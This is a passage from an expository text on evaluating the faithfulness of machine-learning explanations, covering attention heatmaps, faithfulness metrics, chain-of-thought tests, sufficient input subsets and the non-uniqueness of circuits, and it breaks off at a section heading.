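Several measures of faithfulness apply to highlighted words, and they can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common ones. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls without the highlighted words, sufficiency is how close the score stays to the original with only those words, and infidelity is how badly the importance numbers predict the change in score when someone perturbs the input. Shanklin et al. prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

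They argue that the measures disagree because they check different claims. In their view, an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a set of highlighted words does not. The highlighting could mean that the output depends on those words or that those words are enough to produce it, and either can be true without the other. An importance score could be a prediction of what would happen if the word changed, or only a position in a ranking.

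They illustrate the problem with a credit decision. A lender in the United States that rejects an applicant must state the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the model's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. One proposed method, based on Shapley values, divides a joint effect evenly, so the short history and the high credit use get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons then names late payments and inquiries. The notice accurately reflects how the method divides responsibility, but it doesn't help the applicant see what to fix. Correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons, yet an applicant whose figure was wrong would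 have no prompt to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the intended use of an explanation must justify the choice of measure. This partly answers the worry about excuses, because a lender or regulator could fix the claim, the measure and the minimum score before seeing any results. However, the eight existing measures they reconstruct in a common form all use only the model's scores on different inputs. If two models had identical scores on every input, each measure would give any heatmap the same mark for both, however differently the models worked inside. These measures therefore assess faithfulness to a model's behavior, which is a narrower aim than the one Jacovi and Goldberg described.

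### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

The same limit appears in tests of explanations in words. A large language model can explain an answer after giving it, or write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Researchers have devised tests for both:

- Counterfactual edits: insert words into the input. The explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation does not mention those words.
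- Biasing features: add a hint, such as a suggested answer. The explanation fails if the hint changes the answer and the chain does not mention it.
- Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes: cut the chain short, replace it with dots, or plant an error in it. The chain fails if the answer stays the same.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning of the chain and let the model write the rest. The chain fails if the answer changes.

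Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of the existing faithfulness tests measures faithfulness. The tests compare one output with another, so they show only whether a model is self-consistent. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal pathways that happen to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank were the first to run the tests on the same 11 open models and 5 tasks, and the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

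They added their own measure, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They describe it as a small step toward examining the model's internal workings and say explicitly that they do not claim it measures faithfulness. By their measures, models tuned for chat were more self-consistent than the base versions, but they could neither establish nor rule out a link between self-consistency and model size.

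Their criticism is right about counterfactual edits and hints, at least when the explanation passes. (A failure is more informative, because the explanation has then left out something that changed the answer.) It fits the tests that alter the chain of thought less well. A model reads its own chain as it produces the answer, so changing the chain is an intervention on an intermediate step, much like overwriting a number in a half-sorted list. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the difference exact. Let $e_1$ be a problem, $e_2$ the written step, and $\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2)$ the model's final answer after reading both. The model reasons stepwise if

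$$\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2) \quad \text{for every } e_1 \text{ and } e_2,$$

where $f_2(e_2)$ is the correct continuation from the written step, even when that step does not follow from the problem. It skips the step if its answer is always $f(e_1)$, the correct answer to the original problem. Take $(2+3)\times 4$ with the written step $5\times 4$. Either kind of model answers 20, and its chain looks perfectly consistent. Change the step to $6\times 4$, and the stepwise model answers 24 while the step-skipping model still answers 20.

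So an intervention can show whether a model used a written step, which consistency cannot, but not whether that step correctly describes the model's reasoning. A model that ignores the planted 6 did not use the written step, but it may still have added 2 and 3 internally, in which case the original chain described its reasoning correctly. Parcalabescu and Frank raise the related objection that the chain improved performance only marginally in the study that introduced these tests, so a model that ignores a corrupted chain may be answering from the question alone.

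Other researchers have adopted self-consistency as a goal. *Position* (2026) treats tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness as tests of self-consistency and proposes training language models to do better on them. This training may well produce more useful explanations, but it would also make the scores harder to interpret, since a model could learn to match its explanations to its answers without changing how it arrives at either.

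### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava used their edited models to check seven tests of faithfulness. For each question, they paired an explanation that fits the model's edit with one that fits the other version's edit, such as "because Berlin is the capital of France" and "because London is". A good test should score the fitting explanation higher. They call the share of pairs in which a test does this its diagnosticity, and guessing would give 0.5. The table shows their results for chains of thought, first for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and then for Gemma 2 (9 billion).

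| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

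No test consistently beat guessing. Paraphrasing was the most reliable. It scored significantly above 0.5 in five of eight cases, but never above 0.61. On multi-step questions, which are closest to the reasoning that people most want explained, no test did significantly better than chance. Filler tokens scored 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other on the same task. The four tests that Zaman and Srivastava tried on larger versions of Qwen, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement.

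Some of these figures deserve caution. The analogy results mean little because the edits often failed. In more than half of the pairs, the supposedly fitting explanation was less likely under the model than the other one. In the main experiments, an "edit" was a false fact in the prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava changed Qwen's parameters instead, the filler-token score for fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They report correlations of 0.90 or more between the two editing methods, but these are high largely because a couple of tests score near zero with both.

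Those scores are near zero because the tests give only a pass or a fail, both explanations usually get the same result, and a tie counts as a miss. With pass-or-fail scoring, even the score for filler tokens dropped from 0.82 to 0.01 on Qwen's fact-checking pairs. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg on at least one point, since a graded score picks up differences that a pass-or-fail result leaves out.

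In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to do better on one test of faithfulness improves its scores on the others, as it should if the tests all measure one underlying property. They took three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, sampled several chains of thought per question, and trained each model toward the chains that scored highest on a chosen test. Among the four tests that alter the chain, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions, compared with the 36 expected by chance. Training on the test that adds mistakes to the chain lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model scores well on paraphrasing when its answer stays the same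 after the chain is changed, but scores well on the other tests when its answer changes.

The study also included a test that alters the model itself. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes making a model forget the knowledge behind one step of its chain and checking whether its answer changes. If the answer changes, the step probably mattered. An unchanged answer could mean that the forgetting failed, that the model had another valid route to the same answer, or that the chain was unfaithful. The score is therefore a lower bound on faithfulness, and a low score is weak evidence that a chain is unfaithful. Sun and colleagues found that training toward this test improved the chain-altering and CC-SHAP scores in 47 of 55 cases. No transfer among the chain-altering tests was as consistent, which makes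 this result the most encouraging sign of a shared property. However, training also raised accuracy on the science questions by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, so some of the shared gain may reflect better answers and more coherent chains generally. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is valid, and say that no gold standard exists.

Tests also disagree about individual explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports results from two pass-or-fail tests of written explanations on 310 commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on about 48% of the explanations on average, and on about 36% to 54% depending on the model. Two unrelated coin tosses would disagree about as often. One test was more lenient and passed an average of 104 explanations that the other failed, while failing 46 that the other passed. A developer who chose the more lenient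 test after seeing the results could report a pass rate about 19 percentage points higher for the same explanations.

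## Must a valid explanation be the only one?

Jain and Wallace's argument from rival attention weights has four steps:

1. A heatmap that shades "waste" suggests that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste".
2. If so, attending to very different words should have changed the output.
3. Very different weights often leave the output almost the same.
4. The weights therefore do not show that the model gave its output because it attended to those words.

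Most of the dispute is about step 2, which is plausible if "waste" is the only word that counts against the film. It is much less plausible if the review contains several complaints, because a model that attended to a different one might well give the same output.

### Shuffled weights and rival weights

In both of their experiments, Jain and Wallace replace only the attention weights and measure the change in output by total variation distance (TVD). For a film review, TVD is the change in the predicted probability that the review is positive.

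The shuffling experiment compared each text's median change in output over 100 shuffles with its largest attention weight. This was a sensible precaution because shuffling nearly equal weights could not change the output much anyway. Many texts had one large weight and still showed a small median change. A reader of a heatmap for one of these texts would credit the output to one or two words, yet moving the weight to other words made little difference.

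The other experiment looks for the most distant weights that preserve the output. Jain and Wallace measured the distance between two sets of weights by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha \,\|\, m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln (p_t / q_t)$. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when the two sets put no weight on any of the same positions. For each text, an optimizer searched for several rival attention distributions at once, pushing them away from the original and from each other while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original. (For question answering the limit was 0.05, because there are many possible answers and small changes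 to each of them add up.)

For many texts, the search found rivals close to the maximum distance. A high original weight made distant rivals only slightly harder to find. The heatmap that favors "was" over "waste" came from this search.

The main exception was the diabetes records. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights fairly close to the original ones. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words in these records almost determine the diagnosis, so the output falls if the model attends to anything else.

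### Four words and three heatmaps

A small example shows why rivals are easy to find, and why they are not all alike. The output layer multiplies the weighted average of the hidden states by $\theta$, which is the same as giving each position a score $c_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ and averaging the scores:

$$\theta \cdot h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t c_t.$$

Suppose a model reads the four-word review "superb, gripping, if overlong", and the scores of the four positions are 2, 2, 1.5 and −1. The word "if" expresses no opinion. Its hidden state scores 1.5 only because the BiLSTM has mixed in information from "superb" and "gripping". Here are three sets of weights:

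| Word favored | superb (2) | gripping (2) | if (1.5) | overlong (−1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| "gripping" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| "if" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.65 |

All three give the same output, $\sigma(1.65) \approx 0.84$, a fairly confident positive verdict. (Softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come as close as anyone likes.)

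Suppose the model's own weights favor "superb". The weights that favor "gripping" then point to another good reason for the same verdict, since both words praise the film. Someone who says that the model was responding to "superb" can accept that "gripping" would have worked equally well. The heatmap that favors "if" may be accurate about the hidden states, but a reader who takes the shading to be about words will wrongly conclude that the model based its verdict on a conjunction instead of words of praise.

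The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't separate these cases. The "superb" weights are 0.25 from the "gripping" weights and 0.26 from the "if" weights. A search that maximizes this distance will therefore find both compatible and misleading explanations, and the number of distant alternatives doesn't show how many contradict the original.

In Jain and Wallace's example, the rival heatmap looks misleading because "was" is about as uninformative as "if". This makes their remark that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible sound convincing. But readers judge the "was" heatmap wrong from their knowledge of English. Evidence that this model relied on "waste" has to come from elsewhere, such as deleting the word and running the model again.

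### How much freedom do the weights have?

The arithmetic supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the 179 weights of an average film review leave the search too much freedom. The weights must sum to 1, which removes one degree of freedom, and keeping the output fixed removes another. That leaves two degrees of freedom for the four-word review and 177 for the average one. The weights also can't be negative, which limits how far they can move but usually leaves plenty of room.

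A confident output allows even more sets of attention weights. When the original output is 0.01, the search accepts any output up to 0.02, and $\sigma$ stays below 0.02 for every weighted sum below about −3.9. The weights therefore only have to keep the sum below that threshold.

Still, rivals don't exist for every text. If the four scores had been 5, −1, −1 and −1, every heatmap with a weighted sum of 1.65 would give the first word a weight of 0.44, however the rest was divided. This is probably what happened with the diabetic patients. Question answering on CNN articles also left less room for rivals, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights changed the outputs there considerably. The model in that task has to pick out one of many names, so weights that miss the right one are likely to give a different answer.

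The experiments show how widely the evidence for an output is spread over the hidden states. Bibal and colleagues report a consistent later finding by Tutek and Šnajder that all the input tokens had roughly the same influence on the prediction in the models they studied. If every hidden state carries much the same information, the model can average them in almost any proportion with little effect on its output. Whether or not a valid explanation must be unique, Jain and Wallace were right that a heatmap with one dark patch is misleading in such cases, because it suggests that the evidence was concentrated in one place when it was spread over the whole text.

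### "An explanation; not the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the trained model still used one particular set of weights. Someone who took the train to work might have arrived at the same time by bus, but it's still true that she took the train.

The reply that a valid explanation need not be the only one works if an attention heatmap is only a record of which weights the model used, but it works less well if the heatmap is meant to explain why the model produced its output. Suppose a woman took the train and arrived on time, but the bus would also have got her there on time. That counts against the claim that she was on time because she took the train instead of the bus.

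Their other objection, that no trained model had produced the rivals, led them to train a rival model of their own. For each text, its training loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ is the new one. The first term rewards outputs close to the original's, and the second rewards attention weights far from the original's. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts.

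On film reviews, a model trained only to imitate the original's outputs ($\lambda = 0$) differed from the original by an average of 0.011 in output and 0.043 in attention. With $\lambda = 0.0008$, the difference in attention rose to 0.405, while the difference in output rose only to 0.014, and the rival's F1 was 0.906 against the original's 0.902. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the difference in attention reached 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. On the diabetes records, a rival whose attention differed by 0.409 matched the original's F1 of 0.775, but one whose attention differed by 0.646 scored 0.690. Rivals were hardest to find for the patients who had diabetes.

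A rival set of attention weights can be trained to differ from the original, up to a point, with almost no change in the model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also showed that Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easy it is, because choosing weights separately for each text moved them much further from the original for the same change in output. In one positive review, that method moved all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained rival still spread substantial weight over several words.

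### The guide test

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the rival model's weights were useful outside that model. They had already built the original BiLSTM's weights into a simpler model that processes each word by itself, and they now did the same with the rival's weights. The table gives the simpler model's F1 score with each set of weights. The anemia task is to tell chronic from acute cases in hospital discharge summaries.

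| Weights given to the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The retrained rival's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The most revealing result is on IMDB, where the rival's weights gave the simpler model an F1 of 0.700, well below the 0.905 from the original weights and even below the 0.863 from equal weights. The rival's weights therefore directed the simpler model away from the informative words. Yet the rival itself, trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, classified film reviews as well as the original did. Its encoder presumably moved information from the informative words to the hidden states of other words, and its attention drew on those states.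 That makes its heatmap like the one that favors "if".

The results on the other datasets are less clear. The diabetes rival in this test was the one whose own F1 had already dropped to 0.690, so it may have scored poorly as a guide partly because it was a worse model. On the anemia records, the rival was as good a guide as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases, which tend to contain a few telltale words, and to the rival's smaller distance from the original.

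The guide test gives a reason beyond a reader's intuition to prefer one heatmap to another, which the "waste" example lacked. On film reviews, the original weights, unlike the rival's, identify words that carry evidence by themselves. This doesn't prove that the original heatmap is faithful, and the rival's may be just as faithful to the rival. The test also can't show that the film reviews lacked a second set of informative words, because the loss rewarded the rival for moving its attention away from the original's choices, whether or not it moved to informative words.

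Each side eventually conceded much of what the other wanted. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that rival explanations exist for some tasks, and Jain and Wallace allowed that a merely "sufficient" explanation may be acceptable. How much the second concession matters depends on how often a single output has more than one sufficient explanation.

### Several sufficient reasons for one output

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to find them. Suppose a model makes a decision whenever its output $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. A *sufficient input subset* is a set of input features, such as words, that keeps the output at or above $\tau$ when all other features are masked, and no smaller set within it does the same. They mask a word by replacing its embedding with an average one.

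Checking every subset would take too long, so the procedure masks one word at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the output least. It keeps just enough of the longest-surviving words to reach the threshold, and these form the first subset. It then masks that subset and repeats the process on the remaining words, stopping when they can no longer support the decision. The resulting subsets have no words in common.

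Whether a collection has one subset or several depends on how the model combines its evidence. If the output is the maximum of several functions, each of which depends on different words and is enough on its own, the procedure returns one subset for each function. This is like a logical OR, as when either "superb" or "gripping" is enough for a positive verdict. If the output is the minimum of those functions, all of them must reach the threshold, so the procedure returns a single subset containing all their words, like a logical AND. For example, "not" and "bad" together can make a review positive.

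Carter and colleagues show a beer review that an LSTM flagged for its positive aroma. The reviewer praises the smell at length, listing vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, toffee and more, and the procedure found three separate subsets that were each enough for the decision. No one of them is *the* explanation, and it would be odd to reject any of them because of the other two. (Each factor being enough by itself makes this a case of overdetermination.)

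The method also largely meets Jain and Wallace's request that a model with several plausible explanations highlight them all. Masking the whole collection is guaranteed to change the decision, unless the collection covers the entire input. So although no subset is unique, the rest of the input can't support the decision without the collection. The procedure does miss any sufficient subsets that overlap with those already found, because it requires subsets to be disjoint, partly to keep their number manageable. The results also depend on how the model responds to heavily masked texts, which differ greatly from the reviews it was trained on.

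An image can also have several parts that are each enough for a classifier to recognize it. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into a grid of 49 patches. They searched for minimal regions that preserved at least 90% of an image classifier's original confidence when the rest was blacked out. For about 80% of the images, a region of ten patches or fewer was enough. In one photograph of a goldfinch, the classifier could confidently identify the bird from any one of three quite different regions.

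How often an image has more than one valid explanation is uncertain, because the reported figures conflict. One summary gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image, but the breakdown for the same search has 79% of images with exactly one region, 15% with two and 3% with three or four, which would make the average about 1.2. By that breakdown, a little under a fifth of the images have more than one separate explanation, or nearly a third if two regions may share a patch. Either way, requiring uniqueness would mean rejecting correct explanations of thousands of these images, though most images would meet the requirement.

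Showing people only one explanation can leave them less able to predict what a classifier will do. Shitole and colleagues asked 60 students which of two partly covered versions of a picture the classifier would recognize with more confidence. Students who saw an ordinary heatmap answered an average of 5.3 or 5.4 of 10 questions correctly, depending on the type of heatmap, when guessing would give 5. Those who saw a graph of several sufficient regions, which also showed how the classifier's confidence changed as patches were removed, averaged 8.6. According to *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which discusses the same kind of graph, heatmaps did no better than no explanation and may have led people to focus on a single region.

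The extra explanations may not account for the whole gain, because the graph also shows what happens when patches disappear, which is close to what the questions asked. In a follow-up with 40 more students, showing only the sufficient regions led to significantly worse results than showing the full graph. A list of sufficient reasons is more complete than a single reason, but people may need to see how the reasons fit together before they can use it.

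### Several models, each with its own reason

Ross and colleagues are sometimes cited on this question because they proposed a method called "find-another-explanation", but the method finds different models rather than different explanations of the same model. They train a model, mark the inputs with the largest gradients, and train a new model with a penalty for relying on the marked inputs. Repeating this gives a series of models that are often similarly accurate for different reasons. The number of models trained before accuracy collapses is a rough measure of how redundant the data are.

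In one test, researchers added a gray square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinarily trained network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images, because it had learned to rely on the square. The next network in the series, penalized for using the square, was about as accurate as the same design was on images without squares.

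In the training data, either the square or the shape of the digit could explain a correct answer. But it would be a serious mistake to tell the first network's users that both explanations are acceptable, because that network relied heavily on the square and failed when the square stopped being informative. Another model could have reached the same answers in a better way, but that doesn't make the model in use any better.

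Carter and colleagues also found that the words sufficient for one beer-review model were typically not sufficient for another model of a different design. Sufficient reasons are therefore specific to a model, and whether one model has several of them is a separate question from how they differ across models.

### Is there one circuit for one behavior?

The question of uniqueness has come up again in *mechanistic interpretability*, where researchers try to recover the algorithm a network carries out internally. They often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces some behavior of the whole. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can meet the field's standards.

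They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by running it on its own, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

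They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons whose values matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers intervened on those values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. In further experiments, larger networks allowed more explanations, while networks that had to learn several functions at once allowed fewer. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation.

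Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition may overstate the conflict. Their test for a circuit is whether it is sufficient, and two parts of a network can both be sufficient, just as two phrases in a beer review can. Even two readings of one neuron can both be correct. Suppose a neuron's value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2. These readings conflict only if someone claims that the network uses one of these cutoffs and not the other. The result matters because the existing tests don't settle that claim.

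Choosing the smallest circuit would not solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues question why one extra node should disqualify a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter standards, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. This requirement resembles the guarantee that comes with Carter and colleagues' collections, and would probably eliminate many circuits that are sufficient only because the rest of the network duplicates them.

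Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that language models, like small networks that compute logic gates, can yield several circuits for the same task. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed between common and rare tokens, and even between repeated extractions under the same conditions. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with tokens in the other ranges, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

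They concluded that the circuits were different samples of one computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished them. Two different circuit diagrams are therefore not enough to show two different mechanisms, just as two different heatmaps are not enough to show that either is wrong. The result doesn't rule out differences at a finer level, such as in the features inside a component.

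Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found alternative explanations within a single group of neurons. The experiment used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in most cases, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference.

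Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the results. This is consistent with the earlier point that a confident output leaves attention weights more freedom, because a confident answer is hard to move, so there are many ways to preserve it and few to change it. The number of explanations researchers find therefore depends on whether they look for ways to keep an output or ways to change it.

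### Which question does the explanation answer?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation answers a why-question, and that why-questions are contrastive, meaning they are about why one thing happened rather than certain others. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam rather than someone else ate it, why he ate that fruit rather than another, or why he ate it instead of doing something else with it. Each question has its own answer, and the answers don't compete. Context determines which alternatives are meant and what kind of factor counts as relevant. Méloux and colleagues cite van Fraassen for a pragmatic view of their own results, in which having many explanations may not matter if they help people predict or control a model.

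Van Fraassen's account helps separate two questions about the "waste" review that have been confused. One is why the model gave the hidden state at "waste" most of the weight in its average, and not the one at "was". It did so because its attention function gave "waste" a higher score, and the rival weights have no bearing on that. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is correct for this question.

The other question, and the one most readers of a heatmap have in mind, is why the model called the review negative and not positive. Shuffling the weights hardly changed the output, so almost any average of these hidden states would have produced a strongly negative result. The main reason for the verdict therefore lies in the hidden states, not in how they were weighted. Jain and Wallace are right about this question, and the heatmap is a poor answer to it whichever word it favors.

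Having several explanations is therefore harmless when they answer different questions, or when they give different sufficient reasons in answer to the same question. For example, "superb" and "gripping" can both be good reasons for a positive verdict. The second reason undermines only the claim that the first was the only one, or that the verdict would have changed without it. To check either claim, people need a list of every sufficient reason or a test of necessity.

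An explanation of one model can also be valid even if a different model would have a different one. The gray square explained one network, and the shape of the digit explained another. We therefore can't infer the explanation from the outputs alone, and trying to do so is most harmful when someone uses the more respectable explanation to vouch for a model that works the other way.

Having several explanations is a problem when two of them make conflicting claims about the same model, in answer to the same question, and the evidence supports both equally well. If the only evidence for the "waste" heatmap is that its weights produce the output, then the "was" heatmap has the same evidence, and there isn't enough reason to believe either as an account of which word mattered. Further evidence can favor one over the other, as the guide test did to some extent for film reviews. A valid explanation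 therefore doesn't have to be the only one, but looking for rivals is still a good way to test whether it has enough evidence behind it.

The danger is greater when the person choosing among the candidate explanations has an interest in the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts Méloux and colleagues' premise and examines its consequences when someone submits a circuit explanation as evidence. It concludes that such evidence does not hold when the analysis is changed in ways a researcher could defend equally well. A company with several explanations of the same decision that all pass the tests could submit the most flattering one, and a regulator who saw only that one could not tell that others existed.

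## Must the words an explanation highlights be necessary for the output?

Many readers of a heatmap take the dark patch over "waste" to mean that the model would have judged the review differently without that word. This is a claim of causal necessity, and the dispute conflated three versions of it. One is that a model needs its attention layer to classify well, another is that a particular output depends on one attention weight, and the third is that the output depends on one word. None of these claims implies another, and each requires its own experiment.

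### Does the model need its attention layer?

To test this claim, Wiegreffe and Pinter compared their models with versions they retrained with equal attention weights. The table gives the F1 scores for all six datasets.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
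| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so they dropped the two news datasets and kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as a borderline case. In their view, finding other weights that give the same output on the news datasets is not evidence against attention in general. That seems right, but people who draw heatmaps for a news classifier still get a poor explanation. For those tasks, the baseline supports Jain and Wallace's conclusion, though not their argument.

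The baseline also compares two different models. The equal-weights model was trained without attention, while the original was trained with it and may rely on it heavily. A small difference in F1 therefore shows that the task doesn't require attention, but it doesn't show that the original model makes no use of it.

A large difference in F1 between models with learned and equal attention weights does not show that learned attention was necessary for a given output. The equal-weights model's F1 of 0.706 means that it correctly identifies more than half of the diabetic patients, so a model can reach the right answer for many patients without learned attention.

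### Does the output depend on the largest weight?

To test whether a trained model relies on particular weights, researchers have to change them in that model. Serrano and Smith did this with classifiers that sort Yahoo questions into ten topics or predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some of their models attend to all the words of a text at once. Others attend to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Serrano and Smith changed only the sentence weights in these models.

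In their first test, they removed only the largest weight, $\alpha_i$, and rescaled the others:

$$\alpha_t' = \frac{\alpha_t}{1 - \alpha_i} \quad \text{for } t \neq i.$$

Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training. They then ran the output layer again and compared the result with that of removing a randomly chosen weight instead.

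A word with a large attention weight may not be necessary for the output. In the review "superb, gripping, if overlong", "superb" has a weight of 0.7. If that weight is removed, the other three words, which score 2, 1.5 and −1, each get one third of the attention. The weighted sum falls from 1.65 to 0.83 and the output from 0.84 to 0.70, so the model still classifies the review as positive.

Serrano and Smith's models behaved similarly. In the models with a recurrent encoder and attention over sentences, removing the largest attention weight changed the decision in about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a random one changed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith because these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer. They suggested that the evidence is often spread over a text. A question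 about sports may contain several sentences that each suffice to identify the topic, so the model can lose any one of them and still make the same decision.

Still, removing the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one did. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the largest weight. But even when the two weights differed by 0.4, removing one often had nearly the same effect as removing the other.

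Their main test, which removed weights in ranked order until the decision changed, compared four rankings:

- random order;
- the attention weights, from largest to smallest;
- the gradient of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight;
- the gradient multiplied by the attention weight.

Attention often did better than random order but clearly worse than gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, gradients needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Serrano and Smith did not treat gradients as the true order of importance, but these results still show that attention often misses the smallest set.

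The encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder that covered the whole text, the decision often stayed the same until most of the attention weights were removed. It changed sooner when each hidden state contained information only from nearby words, and sooner still without an encoder. In the models without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradients, or better. In the Amazon model of this kind, only 0.5% to 12.4% of texts, depending on the ranking, still received their original decision after half of their words were removed.

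These results depend on counting a weight as important only if it supports the class the model chose. If the model gave a review five stars, a sentence that made four stars more likely would count for little, even if it had a large influence. Serrano and Smith also warn that checking whether the decision changes is too coarse a measure for tasks such as translation, where almost any removal might change the output.

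### From weights to words

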